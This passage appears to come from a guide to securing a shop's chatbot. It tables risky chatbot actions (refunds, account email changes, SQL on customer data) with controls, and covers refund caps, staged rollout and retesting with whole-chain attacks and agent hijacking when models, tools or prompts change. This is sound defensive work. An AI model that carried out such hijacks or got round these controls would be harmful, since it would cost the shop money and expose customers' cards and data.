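| Refund above $300 | Staff believe a false claim | $1,200 for each sofa | Require approval |
| Email in the planner's own words | The shop's address sends a request for card details | Stolen cards and lost trust | Withhold; use fixed wording |
| Change an email address in the chat | A thief takes over the account | Stored cards and order history | Withhold; link to the web page |
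| Write SQL on customer records | Every address leaks | No upper limit | Withhold |
| Accept a sofa order from an absent customer's agent | The agent buys the wrong sofa | A return and perhaps a $1,200 dispute | Withhold at first |

The refund row needs the most thought. A theft that runs from Friday evening until Monday could cost $12,000. With lamps at $89, the alarm at 11 refunds an hour would go off after about $980 in refunds, but it only helps if somebody is there to respond. If the shop can't afford either a $12,000 loss or a weekend shift, it should lower the cap before launch.

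The shop can then open the chatbot to 1% of its customers, about 100 chats a day, with a refund cap of $400. This will reveal common mistakes while limiting the money lost to them, although a patient attacker may wait until the shop raises the cap.

Four kinds of change call for a retest:

- **A new model:** repeat the whole-chain attacks and the honest requests. In StakeBench, changing from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised attack success by 27 percentage points with one agent program and by less than one point with another. The shop should fix the model version in its settings so that the provider can't change it unannounced.
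- **A new tool:** call it directly with bad values, take over each agent that can use it, and add a row to the launch table.
- **A new data source:** add it to the threat table and attack through it, even if the data comes from a trusted supplier.
- **A new prompt:** repeat the whole-chain attacks and the honest requests, even after a small edit. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's concert-ticket test, a safety instruction that protected one model made another easier to attack.

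The direct tool tests take only minutes, so the shop can run them automatically whenever a developer changes the code. The whole-chain attacks take more work, but the shop should repeat them every few months with new techniques, because attackers will change their methods even if the chatbot stays the same.
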